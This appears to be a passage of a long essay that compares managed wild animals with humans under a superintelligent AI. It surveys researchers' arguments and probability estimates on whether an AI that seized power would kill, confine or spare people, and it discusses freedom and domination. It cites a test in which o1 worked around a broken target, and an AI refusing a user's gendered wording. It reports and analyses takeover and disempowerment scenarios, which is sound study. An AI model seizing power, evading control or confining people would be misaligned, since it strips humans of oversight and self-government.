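Many animal welfare scientists hold that an animal can be harmed only by what it feels, so a painless death does it no harm, while many compassionate conservationists think that killing is itself a harm. Beausoleil, who sides with the welfare scientists, sees this as one of the key differences between the two groups and thinks it may be impossible to reconcile. Beausoleil also warns against assuming that nonlethal methods cause less suffering, since animals confined to a shrunken range can go hungry for a long time before they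 die.

Two studies support that warning, within limits. In *Assessing Animal Welfare Impacts in the Management of European Rabbits*, Baker, Sharp and Macdonald (2016) scored common British methods on the Sharp and Saunders scale. For crows, shooting scored as less harmful than two months of scaring with gas guns, and trapping the birds and breaking their necks scored worst. For rabbits, fencing scored as less harmful than a shot to the head. Since the scale ignores the loss of life, the crow result means only that a good shot causes less distress than weeks of loud bangs. The rabbit result is stronger evidence, because fencing scored better even though the scale gave no weight to the deaths of the rabbits that were shot.

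*Assessing animal welfare in invasive bird management* (López-Rull, Blanco-González and colleagues, 2026) reports levels of a stress hormone in 63 monk parakeets in Madrid. The hormone averaged 41 nanograms per millilitre in birds held in cloth bags for between ten minutes and three and a half hours, 4 in birds sampled within three minutes of capture, and 2.4 in birds that a marksman had just shot. The low figure for shooting was almost inevitable, because the hormone takes minutes to rise and those birds died before it could. The figure for the bags is more informative, because it shows that being caught and held is very stressful for a wild bird even if nobody injures it. Every programme that moves or confines animals begins by catching and holding them.

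Nonlethal methods are not always kind. A bull elephant that starved at Horowpathana probably suffered more than one killed by a single good shot. That does not make killing kinder in general, because horses on a quiet pasture, elephants on birth control and gorillas with a vet nearby probably have far more good days than bad ones, and a measure that counts only suffering leaves out the good days.

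## Whether AI in control would keep humans alive, and on what terms

In all five cases, people had decided to spare the animals. Researchers disagree about whether AI systems that seized power would spare humans. The dispute mostly concerns *superintelligence*, AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task. Some think such a system would almost certainly kill everyone. Others think it might well keep people alive, because doing so would take so few of its resources. Both camps expect people to lose control of the future.

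### Why an indifferent AI would kill people

Nate Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a worldwide ban on building superintelligence. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), he describes an AI that neither likes nor dislikes humans and has other goals. It would still have reasons to use up what people live on. It would burn forests, crops and bodies for energy if they yielded more than it took to collect them. It would also have reason to collect the sun's energy, and surrounding the sun with solar collectors would freeze Earth, even if the AI never touched anyone.

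Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that the size of space gives an AI that doesn't care about people no reason to spare Earth, contrary to the common reply that it could take the rest and leave Earth alone. Earth receives only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sun's light. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune would be $77, and Arnault doesn't send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it, though he might spend it on something he wanted. Similarly, an AI that wanted people alive could keep them alive even in a small solar system, since eight billion human bodies use about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

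Gains from trade may not give an indifferent AI enough reason to leave people alone, even though two countries can both gain from trade when one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 26 hours of labour to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, each country gets the same food as before, but Freedonia works only 25 hours and Sylvania 45. This calculation assumes that both countries go on existing. It doesn't compare trading with Sylvania to seizing its land, which might benefit Freedonia more. A weaker party's work may also be worth less than its upkeep. After cars arrived, horses could still pull carts, but often not profitably enough to pay for their hay.

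Soares also uses the example of horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the car. Those that remain survive because some people like having them around. America's captive wild horses fit this pattern well. The government has no use for them but keeps them alive because enough people object to killing them.

Soares gives another reason, unrelated to resources, why an AI might kill people. People who had built one superintelligence could build a second, which might threaten the first, and he thinks the AI would find it easier to kill them than to watch them forever.

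This all assumes an AI with ambitious goals. Yudkowsky argues that companies will build that kind because they want systems that solve hard problems, and training for hard problems produces persistence. He cites a security test of OpenAI's o1 model in which the program it was supposed to break into had failed to start, so the model started a new copy and had it print the answer. If an AI abandoned its work to run on a single solar panel somewhere remote, the company would consider it a failure and build another.

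The argument that a superintelligence would kill everyone is convincing if the AI cares nothing for people. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, The Argument's review of a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, accepts that most things a superintelligence might do would kill everyone as a side effect, unless it wanted to protect them. The reviewer is less sure that developers cannot train an AI to want that, and the book does not settle the question.

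### The argument from small costs

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, replied to Soares's essay in the comments by asking how much an AI would gain from killing everyone. Keeping Earth livable would slow the AI's industrial growth, but Christiano guessed that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. The AI would lose between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources it could eventually reach in space. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on things they care about only slightly. An AI with even that much concern for people could be willing to give up the resources needed to keep them alive.

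Christiano still put the chance that a takeover would kill billions at about 50%. But he thought total indifference was a less likely cause than three others. Rival AI systems might fight, and in a war a delay of a few days can decide who wins. A fairly weak AI might have to kill people to take power. Or an AI might have a goal incompatible with human life, such as turning Earth into a giant data centre.

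Keeping humans alive may be easier for an AI than the animal cases suggest. Sri Lanka could not afford to feed all its elephants in parks, but an AI with the resources of a solar system would need almost none of them to feed humanity.

Soares replied that he had written only about an AI that didn't care about people at all. He thinks making a superintelligence care even slightly is almost as hard as giving it good values.

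### Whether slight concern would be enough

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt develops the argument that keeping humans alive would take only a tiny share of an AI's resources. One commenter objected that a billionth of the universe is still enormous. Vladimir Nesov, who also expects humans to survive (*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*), estimates that about four billion galaxies are within reach, so a billionth of them would be four galaxies. An AI might like the idea of keeping Earth but still prefer what it could do with four galaxies.

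The commenter compared this to buying fruit. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, unless they like variety, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. In the same way, an AI that valued people only slightly might give them nothing.

Greenblatt answered that he used "slight concern" to mean a willingness to give up a billionth of one's resources for someone, which is stronger than a mild preference. He thinks such concern is fairly natural, since even people who try to do the most good overall probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. Another commenter called this concern a human quirk that a superintelligence would be unlikely to share.

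The disagreement is about how an AI's motives would work, and nobody can yet settle it by experiment. Systems that learn from human writing could pick up the human habit of leaving others alone when doing so requires little sacrifice, but heavy training to achieve goals could weaken or eliminate it.

Yudkowsky and Soares also object, in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that an AI could care about people a little in many ways, most of which would turn out badly (*Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*). *Won’t AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, from the same supplement, applies this to conservation. People campaign for pandas and neglect the giant earwig. Given the technology, they might also alter wasps whose larvae eat other insects alive. An AI with a similar urge to conserve might keep humans but remove their loneliness or their music.

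This is a better argument against expecting a good future than against expecting survival. Edited humans would still be alive, though Greenblatt would count some of them as dead. His definition of death includes making people extremely different without their informed consent.

### Estimates of how many people would die

Greenblatt guesses that a takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI that goes badly against its developers' intentions, would have about a 25% chance of killing everyone within 300 years. About 50% of people alive at the time would die on average, with each possible outcome weighted by its likelihood.

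He starts with industrial growth, which would kill everyone if the AI had no motive to prevent it. He puts the chance of at least a slight motive at 85%. The AI might care about people itself, or other powerful beings, such as aliens, might reward it for sparing them. He then allows a 20% chance that a slight motive fails to save people, so the chance that it succeeds is about 70% overall (0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68). He also gives perhaps a 30% chance that the AI cares a lot, and notes that it might not want rapid growth at all. After including these possibilities, he puts the chance that industry kills a large share of humanity at roughly 25%.

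| Cause of death | Chance that it kills everyone | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 15% | About 30% of people die in expectation |
| An AI that wants people dead or drastically changed | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, including failed attempts | 5%, if industry does not kill everyone | About 25% of people die in expectation, on the same condition |

The chances of extinction add up to 24%, which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die. That adds about 26 percentage points (0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.26), bringing the expected share of people who die to roughly 50%.

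The arithmetic is reasonable, but the result depends heavily on the 85%, which is a guess. Someone who put the chance of a slight motive at 10% would get only an 8% chance that this motive would save people from industrial growth (0.10 × 0.80), and would expect nearly everyone to die. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and very speculative, and they are most useful for showing which assumptions matter.

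Greenblatt also explains how a slight motive to keep humans alive might fail. The AI might be so impatient that a month's delay seemed a serious loss. Several AIs might be in an industrial race in which none could slow down without falling behind. Or the AI might never get round to protecting humans, much as human organizations tend to neglect their smallest priorities. Sri Lanka's wildlife department, for example, lost track of 31 of the 52 elephants it had confined at Horowpathana.

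A commenter named Levin, replying to Greenblatt, expects a takeover to kill about 89% of people. Levin thinks people would fight back if they saw the planet becoming unlivable, and that the AI would then exterminate them to remove the threat. Levin also thinks human defences would tend to hold until they collapsed all at once. Levin therefore expects either few people to die or nearly everyone, much as most fatal airliner crashes kill either a few passengers or all of them.

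The 89% comes from a forecast that also covers futures without a takeover.

| What happens | Levin's probability |
|---|---|
| Extinction, or a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions | 29% |
| AI kills between 1% and 99% of people | 8% |
| AI kills fewer than 1% | 63% |

If the middle group loses half its people on average, the first two rows give (0.29 + 0.08 × 0.5) ÷ 0.37 ≈ 0.89. This assumes that none of the futures in the last row involves a takeover. If AI systems could seize power while killing hardly anyone, the figure should be lower. Levin's point about resistance is still good because it links causes of death that Greenblatt mostly estimates separately.

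A commenter on Soares's essay initially estimated a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance of human extinction if it did, which makes the chance of extinction after a takeover about 33%. The commenter later decided that both outcomes were notably less likely.

In 2026 Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. Multiplying that by Greenblatt's 50% would give an expected death toll of more than one person in six (0.35 × 0.5 = 0.175). *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, also from the book's supplement, treats survival as possible but very unlikely. It compares the book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a doctor might conceivably save them.

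### Gorillas, monkeys and extinct species

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that humanity's fate would depend on a superintelligence, just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. This comparison of power shows how much could be at stake, but not what the superintelligence would do. Mountain gorillas depend entirely on people, yet their numbers have grown.

In a 2025 online discussion of an essay by MIRI, a defender of the essay argued that people never set out to destroy the habitats of monkeys and apes. They had better uses for the land, took about 96% of everything, and only then began to argue about conservation. Shlegeris replied that people do make small sacrifices for monkeys, spending more on them than a billionth of human resources (about $100,000 a year). He thought the comparison implied that many humans would die but some would survive, since monkey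 numbers are down by perhaps 90% (an estimate he got from an AI).

The defender answered that the comparison was only an aid to intuition, and that an AI might be much less kind than people are. Shlegeris largely agreed that it would probably be less kind. He put the chance that it would care just enough to prevent extinction at about 40%, and thought that possible deals with other powerful beings made extinction less likely than not. Their positions were therefore closer than they seemed. Even if AI systems turned out about as kind as people, the comparison with monkeys would suggest mass death, with some survivors.

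*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) draws on other species more systematically. It uses the share of species that die out after a much more capable one appears as a starting estimate of the chance of human extinction within 50 years of superhuman AI. The weighted average is 6.7%, but the measures behind it range from zero to 67%.

The spread depends mostly on which species count as "much more capable". About half of the world's megafauna, its largest animals, died out soon after humans reached them. Freitas-Groff also divides that figure by eight, the number of great ape species, because the other great apes are intelligent too but wiped out no species. This gives about 6%, and dividing by all 450 or so primate species gives 0.1%. Freitas-Groff also gives half the weight to the assumption that AI would move no faster than early humans, who caused roughly no extinctions in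 their first 50 years.

Dividing by the number of apes makes sense for someone who doesn't know whether AI will ever dominate, since chimpanzees never did, but it makes little sense once AI has taken over, because only humans have held that kind of power. The figures for humans alone are much higher. Half the megafauna has been lost, and 16% of mammal species could disappear within 100 years.

Even these are weak evidence about humans. The share of species that die out can differ from the probability that one particular species will. The megafauna were large animals that people could hunt, while humans number eight billion, live almost everywhere and can plan their own defence. Extinction counts also leave out declines in surviving species, and the same document gives an average fall of 69% in wildlife populations since 1970. Freitas-Groff offers all this as a rough starting point. Across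 all the comparisons considered, including some with corporations and earlier inventions, AI control of the resources people now use looks much more likely than human extinction.

### How humans differ from managed animals

Grace (2023) thinks ants could do jobs that people would happily pay for, but people don't trade with them because nobody can explain the job to an ant or agree with it on a price. People and AI systems can do both, which weakens the common claim that AI would no more trade with humans than humans trade with ants.

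To bargain with an AI, people would still need something to offer and a way to hold the AI to the deal. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models four worlds, each worse for people than the last. In the first, people can punish the AI. In the second, they can't, but rival AIs compete for what people produce. In the third, the AI has no rivals, and in the fourth, it also has no long-term stake in humanity. The model is a useful corrective to the idea that a vast gap in power guarantees disaster. Speech helps people most in the first two worlds, and after a complete takeover it might help the AI more than it helps people.

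Humans are also more dangerous than elephants. A displaced bull elephant can raid a village, but humans could organise a rebellion or build a rival superintelligence. This threat gives people some bargaining power before a takeover. After a takeover, it would give an AI that had won only narrowly a reason to kill them, while an AI that had won overwhelmingly could safely leave them alive under close watch.

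Humans made the AI and supplied most of what it learned from, whereas elephants had no part in making the wildlife department. Nesov suggests that training on human writing might leave an AI with about as much goodwill as people would feel towards a civilization of intelligent octopuses, which is enough to save it from dying out if doing so were safe and took few resources. One commenter pointed out that human writing also records what people did to indigenous peoples and extinct animals. Greenblatt adds that an AI might come to want something specific and harmful done with people because they feature so heavily in its training, although he thinks this fairly unlikely. Having made the AI probably helps people on balance, but developers would be unwise to count on it.

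An AI might understand human needs far better than Kruger's managers understood orphaned elephants. It would then be less likely to harm people by mistake, and people could tell it what was wrong. But understanding people would also make it better at controlling them, just as understanding baboon behavior helps Cape Town's rangers keep the animals out of the suburbs.

The most worrying difference is that no outsiders could restrain the AI. Voters, courts and tourists help protect managed animals, but they would have no influence over an AI that had seized effectively all power. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, another part of the book's supplement, explains that factory farms treat chickens a little better only because some people with power care about chickens. If there were several AIs, a humane faction might do the same for humans, but the AIs could also race each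 other, which would make sparing people a greater disadvantage.

Finally, a mature superintelligence may have no use for people. Factory-farmed animals suffer because people want their meat and eggs at the lowest price. Nesov's essay argues that an AI that got nothing from humans would have no such reason to make them miserable. The supplement also says that being useful can be terrible for an animal. For example, farmers have bred some chickens to grow breasts so large that the birds cannot walk.

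If people were of no use to an AI in control, only its concern for them would keep them alive. Samuel Butler expected machines to treat people well because they would need people, and *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) examines when that might be true. If AI systems sometimes fail and people choose which ones to restore, systems that serve people well have an advantage. That advantage shrinks as AI systems learn to restore themselves, and an AI population that no longer needs people can keep growing while the human population declines.

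Animals kept because they are useful are not always treated as they are on factory farms. Myanmar's timber elephants worked in the forest and lived far longer than elephants in zoos. People might also do quite well if they remained useful in ways that suited them, but it is hard to name work of that kind that a superintelligence could not do itself with fewer resources.

### What a cheap reprieve might look like

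An AI that cared only slightly about people might preserve them in whatever way used the fewest resources. Greenblatt thinks that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's eventual resources. Boiling the oceans and keeping people in a shelter would take less. *Uploading* them, which means scanning their brains and running the minds on computers, might take only a trillionth. In the discussion of Greenblatt's essay, Nesov noted that an AI determined to use even less could let everyone die and later recreate humanity from genetic data and internet archives. This would count as success under a standard that considers only whether the species exists.

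If people stayed on Earth in their own bodies, they would probably live under guard. One commenter answered Soares's worry about rival AIs by suggesting several superintelligent police per person, which would take few resources compared with feeding that person. These police would be there partly to stop people from building another AI, whereas mountain gorillas have guards mainly to keep poachers away.

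Nesov is more hopeful about daily life. He argues that once an AI had set resources aside for people, it could use its full intelligence to give them the best life those resources allowed, including real problems to solve for themselves. It would mainly restrict how far people could expand. That would eventually limit their numbers too, as it does for elephants on a South African reserve, though the limit might be very distant.

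Yudkowsky and Soares describe much worse outcomes in their supplement, including an AI that grants every wish until somebody wishes for the end of humanity, and one that holds people to the moral values of the 2020s forever. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, the survival story they consider most plausible is that the AI keeps records of dead humans and sells them to distant aliens, who run digital copies of those humans in a kind of zoo. They present these scenarios as illustrations rather than predictions.

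The main uncertainty is what the AI would care about. A manager who wants a baboon troop to exist can put it in a small enclosure, but one who wants baboons to live as they would choose has to leave them some of the mountain. Greenblatt's argument about the resources needed to keep humans alive makes survival more plausible, but it gives little indication of whether an AI would want people just to exist or to live as they would choose.

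### Losing control without a takeover

People could also lose control without any AI seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call this *gradual disempowerment* in *Position*. As Kulveit summarises the argument in *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, economies, states and cultures serve people largely because they need people. Companies need workers, for example, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI gets better and cheaper at these jobs, institutions need people less and face less pressure to treat them well.

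The same could happen to culture. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to the paper, highlights its point that cultures have had to keep their members productive, and therefore alive. If machines did the work, a way of life that harmed people could spread without ruining the society that adopted it.

Sri Lanka's elephants are disappearing from land that people develop, through loss of habitat rather than capture and relocation. Something similar could happen to humans if AI-run businesses bid up the price of land and energy until people without wages could not afford homes or children.

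People would start with advantages that no elephant has, such as property, votes and courts. They could tax the machines and live on the proceeds for as long as they controlled the government. But Kulveit and colleagues expect that control to weaken, since a state that no longer depended on its citizens' work would have less reason to listen to them.

Critics have questioned the paper's assumptions. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* argues that the paper relies on today's institutions serving people well enough to correct their own mistakes. If those institutions already serve people badly, people have less to lose, but also less protection if things get worse. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress, although that has been a fairly safe assumption so far.

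*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for early signs of human disempowerment in real conversations with chatbots. It focuses on cases where relying on AI leaves people with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgements that are not really their own. Taking a machine's advice is not a problem in itself. The study suggests that teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone even if the teams' work no longer reflected human values. That would link individuals' reliance on AI to a wider loss of human control, although the study does not show that this has happened.

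People could stay numerous and rich throughout their disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore judges whether disempowerment is permanent by people's chances of regaining influence, rather than by how much work machines do. A country that lets AI run its power grid is not permanently disempowered if its voters can still decide to take back control of the grid and its engineers still know how to run it.

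## Whether good care can make up for lost freedom

People with no say over their future could be healthier and richer than people are now if the AI in control were kind enough. Whether that would make up for their lost freedom depends on why freedom matters. Philosophers have debated this question at length in the case of captive animals, which can be well cared for without being free.

### Whether animals need freedom for its own sake

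Cochrane (2009), in *Do Animals Have an Interest in Liberty?*, argues that most animals benefit from freedom only because of what it brings them. The argument has three premises:

1. Something is in an animal's interest only if it makes life go better for that animal.
2. Freedom makes life go better in itself only for those who can form, revise and pursue their own idea of a good life.
3. Most animals can't do this. They have desires and act on them, but they show no sign of asking themselves whether those desires are worth having.

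So if a captive animal has everything that freedom would have brought it, captivity does it no harm.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which Cochrane supports with two human examples. In the film *The Truman Show*, Truman Burbank has a pleasant life and a loving wife, but he doesn't know that she is an actor and that his life is a television programme. The other example is a slave who gets what she wants because she was raised to want only to serve her master. Most people think that both would be better off free, even if freedom made them less happy. Cochrane thinks this is because both could have planned their own lives, but somebody else did it for them. A horse bred and trained for show-jumping doesn't lose anything of that kind.

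Cochrane's view doesn't excuse bad treatment. He thinks close confinement always harms polar bears and elephants, because they need large habitats to avoid frustration. He would also ban zoos from keeping great apes, whales and dolphins, since these animals may be able to reflect on their own aims. But on his view, a wild horse kept on a quiet government pasture would have lost little apart from its companions and whatever else it misses.

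Cochrane also rejects the idea that an animal is better off living as its species does in the wild. Stags naturally fight over mates, and the losers can suffer painful injuries. Fighting may make a stag a better example of its species without improving its life.

### Two replies on behalf of animals

In the National Humanities Center's *The Ethics of Captivity* (2011), Lori Gruen replies to Cochrane that animals can direct their own lives without an idea of the good life. Many store food for later, choose their companions, deceive rivals, and make and break alliances. Gruen thinks the freedom to do such things is valuable in itself. *Animals Do Have an Interest in Liberty*, another reply to Cochrane, also holds that being able to act for oneself is enough to have an interest in liberty.

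Cochrane had already answered a similar argument from Tom Regan by saying that a well-kept pet dog can pursue its desires for food, company and exercise without being free. That is convincing for a dog, but less so for Cape Town's captured baboons, which can eat and groom each other inside their enclosure but can't choose where to travel or which troop to join. Vets are also to stop them from breeding, and *Incarcerating Animals and Egregious Losses of Freedoms* counts control over breeding among the freedoms that captors take away. Cochrane could say that this loss matters only if the baboons feel it, and Gruen's argument doesn't show that an animal can be worse off for losing something it never misses.

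Gruen's other objection concerns dignity. She quotes a description of a bear at the Moscow Circus that wore a frilly apron and pushed a toy baby carriage around the ring. Gruen thinks such treatment wrongs an animal even if it doesn't suffer, because its captors have made it into something it is not.

In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka start from politics rather than animals' minds. They propose treating domesticated animals as fellow citizens and wild animals as sovereign communities, with a right to their land and to run their own lives on it. Wild animals qualify because they can feed themselves, avoid danger and raise their young without human direction. People may still help them, as long as they don't end up governing them. By this standard, a vet may remove a snare from a gorilla's wrist, but driving elephant herds off their range to make room for farms is close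 to colonisation.

This proposal explains how taking a community's land could wrong it even if every member were well fed. It is weak on enforcement because elephants can't defend a border against a government. Their sovereignty would last only as long as people chose to respect it. Humans under a much more powerful AI would be in the same position.

### From captive animals to captive humans

Cochrane's reason for giving animals' freedom less weight is also a reason to give human freedom more. If freedom matters in itself to those who can form their own aims, confinement harms humans even when they are comfortable. This would be true even if an AI were as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above horses, because the argument depends on humans' own abilities, which don't change when something more intelligent exists.

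But the argument is a weaker defense of human freedom than it seems. Cochrane writes that a slave with a kindly master can't form and pursue her own idea of a good life. A kind enough master might let her choose her work, religion and friends, and never stop her from changing her mind. She would then form and pursue her own aims without being free, just as Cochrane's pet dog pursues its desires. Confinement damages people's aims only where it blocks them. A prison cell blocks nearly all of them, but a border around the solar system would block very few for anyone now alive.

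Harming people is also not always wrong. Governments sometimes confine people to stop a dangerous disease from spreading, and most people accept this if the danger is real. An AI that confined people would therefore wrong them only if it lacked a good enough reason, and saving a tiny share of its resources would not be a good enough reason.

Cochrane also accepts that infants and people with severe mental disabilities don't have this interest in freedom for its own sake, although they do have interests in staying alive and not suffering. His argument therefore shows that confinement harms most adults when it stops them living as they choose, but it doesn't show what would be wrong with a ruler who could stop them and never did.

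### The kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit explains this by equating freedom with the absence of *domination*, which means being subject to another's unchecked power to interfere, whether or not that power is used. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), he traces the idea to ancient Rome, where a slave was unfree no matter how much the master allowed. A kind master might let a slave marry, travel and keep her earnings, but he could withdraw that permission at any time.

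In Pettit's modern example, an employer could fire a worker for speaking out about politics but lets the worker speak anyway, so the worker has latitude but not freedom. Interference includes removing an option, penalizing it, lying about it and making credible threats.

Pettit accepts some imbalances of power, provided people are secure in their basic liberties, such as speaking, associating with others and moving house. His test is whether they could look one another in the eye without having good reason to be afraid or deferential. Someone can lack this freedom without knowing it, because another's power over them exists whether or not they notice it.

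The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whom Pettit is answering, thinks the deeper complaint is about ranking below another person. Kolodny applies this only to relations between individual people, so in his view humans would not be inferior to an AI, just as citizens are not inferior to a state. Pettit's idea is more useful here because an AI could have unchecked power over people without being part of their social hierarchy.

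### A benevolent AI as master

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's theory to Marvin Minsky's remark about pets. Sparrow argues that a superintelligent AI would dominate people even if it were entirely friendly, because "the pets of kind owners are still pets." Even if it asked people what they wanted and then did it, they could not overthrow it if it stopped listening, as citizens can ultimately overthrow a government. People would also have good reason to flatter it, much as cats and dogs work to please whoever feeds them.

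Sparrow considers an AI whose makers guarantee that it will never want to harm anyone. He thinks people would still be unfree under it, because it could harm them if it wanted to. They would be free only if it were unable to act against their interests. Sparrow doubts that anyone could build such a limit into a superintelligence, and he thinks that doing so might also lock in a mistaken idea of what people's interests are. He concludes that concern for freedom is a strong reason to stop research that might lead to superintelligence.

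Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that Sparrow's reasoning would also count against a perfectly good God, who would have unchecked power over people. Anyone who would like such a God to exist has to reject part of the argument. Luck rejects the assumption that people should want to be completely free. In his example, decadent humans decide to destroy every alien civilization that might threaten their luxury. An AI that can never act against human interests would let them, while one that can overrule them would step in. Luck thinks the second AI is better, even though it dominates people. It would leave them as much freedom as possible while keeping the power to stop them for the right reasons.

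The example shows that freedom from domination isn't the only thing that matters. It is much less reassuring as a guide to building an AI, because it stipulates that the AI is right. Developers would have to find out whether their AI was good, whereas a perfectly good God is good by definition. Luck admits he has little confidence that a friendly AI would be the right kind of ruler. He also compares it to a parent, since parents unavoidably have power over their children. But courts can remove a child from a cruel parent, and a parent's power ends as the child grows up.

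Rost (2026) asks in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* whether institutions could solve the problem. Rost imagines a superintelligent AI with a limited job, such as checking that countries keep to a treaty. A constitution restricts its powers, humans can suspend or replace it, and its mandate regularly comes up for renewal. Rost also assumes the AI at least tries to do its job. People might still be unable to control it, since a right to overrule the AI is worth little if they can't tell when to use it or can't make the AI obey.

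When a human institution dominates people, they can restrict its mandate or replace its officials. Rost argues that such reforms would fail against an AI because its power comes from the gap between its abilities and theirs. He concludes that Pettit's theory assumes rulers and ruled are roughly equal in ability and needs new work to cover this case. Rost allows that several AI systems checking one another might change the analysis. That is probably the best hope for an institutional solution, although people would still need some reason to trust those systems.

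*Digital Domination* (2025) argues that today's AI systems already dominate their users. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) gives the example of an AI that refuses to put gendered language into an email, and so imposes somebody else's values on the user. On this account, if such restrictions are coercive, the main coercer is whoever set them. People can sue or regulate a company that does this, or stop using its products, but after an AI takeover there would be no company left to sue.

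### Whether unused power does any harm

A welfarist, who judges a life only by how well it goes for the one living it, can reply that an unused power harms no one. No wild horse in America is worse off because the law still contains an unused power to destroy healthy ones. Humans in the horses' place would read every budget request and worry that the power might be used, but the harm would then come from the worry. If people didn't know about the power, or trusted its holder completely, a welfarist would have no objection.

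The philosopher Ian Carter, quoted in *Freedom and Actual Interference*, takes a middle position. He thinks domination makes people less free, but only because it makes interference more likely. On that view, a master who was certain never to interfere would not make anyone less free.

Pettit replies that people have two separate reasons for concern. One is the chance that the powerful will turn against them. The other is that they are in someone's power at all, which remains a concern however small that chance is. He distinguishes being in someone's power from the mere possibility that a dominating power will arise one day. People who have not yet built a superintelligence face only that possibility, whereas people living under one would be dominated.

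It is hard to settle whether the second reason has any force of its own. Many people would refuse to become the property of even a very kind owner, which suggests that it does, but their refusal may also reflect how slavery has usually turned out. In practice, the two views should mostly agree about AI. Nobody could be certain that an AI ruler with unlimited power would stay kind. Even a small yearly chance of change would add up over thousands of years, and people would have no way to remove the ruler if it changed.

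Another common reply is that humans already live under powers they don't control, such as governments and large employers. In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, Simpson (2017) turns this into an objection to Pettit's whole theory. To be free of domination by the government, the people must be strong enough to resist it. But a people that strong could also dominate any individual, so someone always has the power to dominate.

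Pettit answers that a group can have the power to do one thing together but not another. Drivers avoid collisions by all following the rules of the road, but they can't attack cyclists together, because they share no plan for it. Elections, courts and protests likewise give the people ways to restrain a government, but no ready plan for persecuting one person. This answer works better for stable democracies than for angry majorities, which have sometimes quickly found plans for persecution.

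Even if Simpson is right that nobody can be perfectly free, some people are much less free than others. Pettit lists three powers a state must lack for its citizens to be free: to keep people from leaving, to single out individuals for different treatment, and to make whatever general laws it likes. Citizens can limit all three with a constitution, independent courts and elections. An AI in full control would have all three powers. It could promise not to use them, but nobody could hold it to that promise.

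### Wolves that became dogs

Good care might eventually change people until they no longer wanted their freedom back. In the 2025 online discussion about humans and monkeys, the defender of MIRI's essay also used the example of wolves. The defender argued that wolves 20,000 years ago, if asked, would not have chosen to become dogs, penned in, controlled and altered as a higher power pleased. The defender concluded that anyone who wants a similar future for humanity is no friend of what humans value.

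Many dogs seem content, however, and dogs don't wish to be wolves. So the example raises the question of whether the wolves' judgement or the dogs' should count.

The comparison is imperfect in two ways. First, a wolf can't compare two kinds of life, so the answer people imagine it giving is their own. Second, people produced dogs by breeding the tamer animals over many generations, not by changing individual wolves. A dog can't complain that it would have been better off as a wolf, because without that breeding it would never have existed. Philosophers call this the *non-identity problem*. If an AI altered humans in the same way, their tame descendants would have no such complaint either, but people alive now would have reason to object, since many of them care what becomes of their descendants. An AI might also change living adults through drugs or skilful persuasion, and then the same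 person would have wanted one thing before and another afterwards.

People who judge a change before it happens know what they stand to lose, and nobody has yet tampered with their opinion. But their objections can't always be decisive, because each generation ends up with values that its ancestors would have disliked. Many slaveholders would have hated a world without slavery, but that is not a reason to reject such a world.

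People's contentment after losing their freedom is poor evidence of good care if their ruler produced it, even though they are the ones who have to live the life. Gruen points out that people can adjust their desires to fit an oppressive or confined life and then feel that all is well. Cochrane's contented slave is an extreme case of this. An AI that was good enough at changing minds could make people content with almost any treatment.

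A sociologist who commented on Gruen's essay objected that nobody's desires are purely their own. Families, schools and markets shape what people want before they make any choices, so it may make more sense to compare kinds of control than to contrast control with freedom. This is largely right, but some kinds of influence are worse than others. A school can teach children to criticise it, and they will meet adults who disagree with it, but a ruler who removed the wish for freedom would leave nobody who wanted to object.

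The best evidence would therefore be informed agreement before the change, from people who could refuse. It would be stronger still if they could later reverse the change. Humans, unlike wolves, could give that kind of agreement if they were asked while they could still refuse.

### A well-fed population with a limit on births

Suppose an AI takes over without killing anyone. It keeps the human population at eight billion and gives everyone food, housing and excellent medical care. People run their own towns, but they may not leave Earth, and the AI decides how many children are born. It listens to complaints, but nobody can overrule it. None of the philosophers considers this exact case, so the verdicts below are inferences from their views.

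| View | What it looks at | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Welfarist | How well people's lives go for them | Acceptable if people are content |
| Cochrane | Whether people can form and pursue their own aims | Harmful to would-be parents and explorers, less so to others |
| Gruen | Whether people direct their own lives, and with what dignity | Wrong, above all because of the control over births |
| Donaldson and Kymlicka | Who governs the community and its land | Wrong unless people agreed to the border and set the limit themselves |
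| Pettit and Sparrow | Whether people can check the ruler | Unfree, and lifting both limits would not help |
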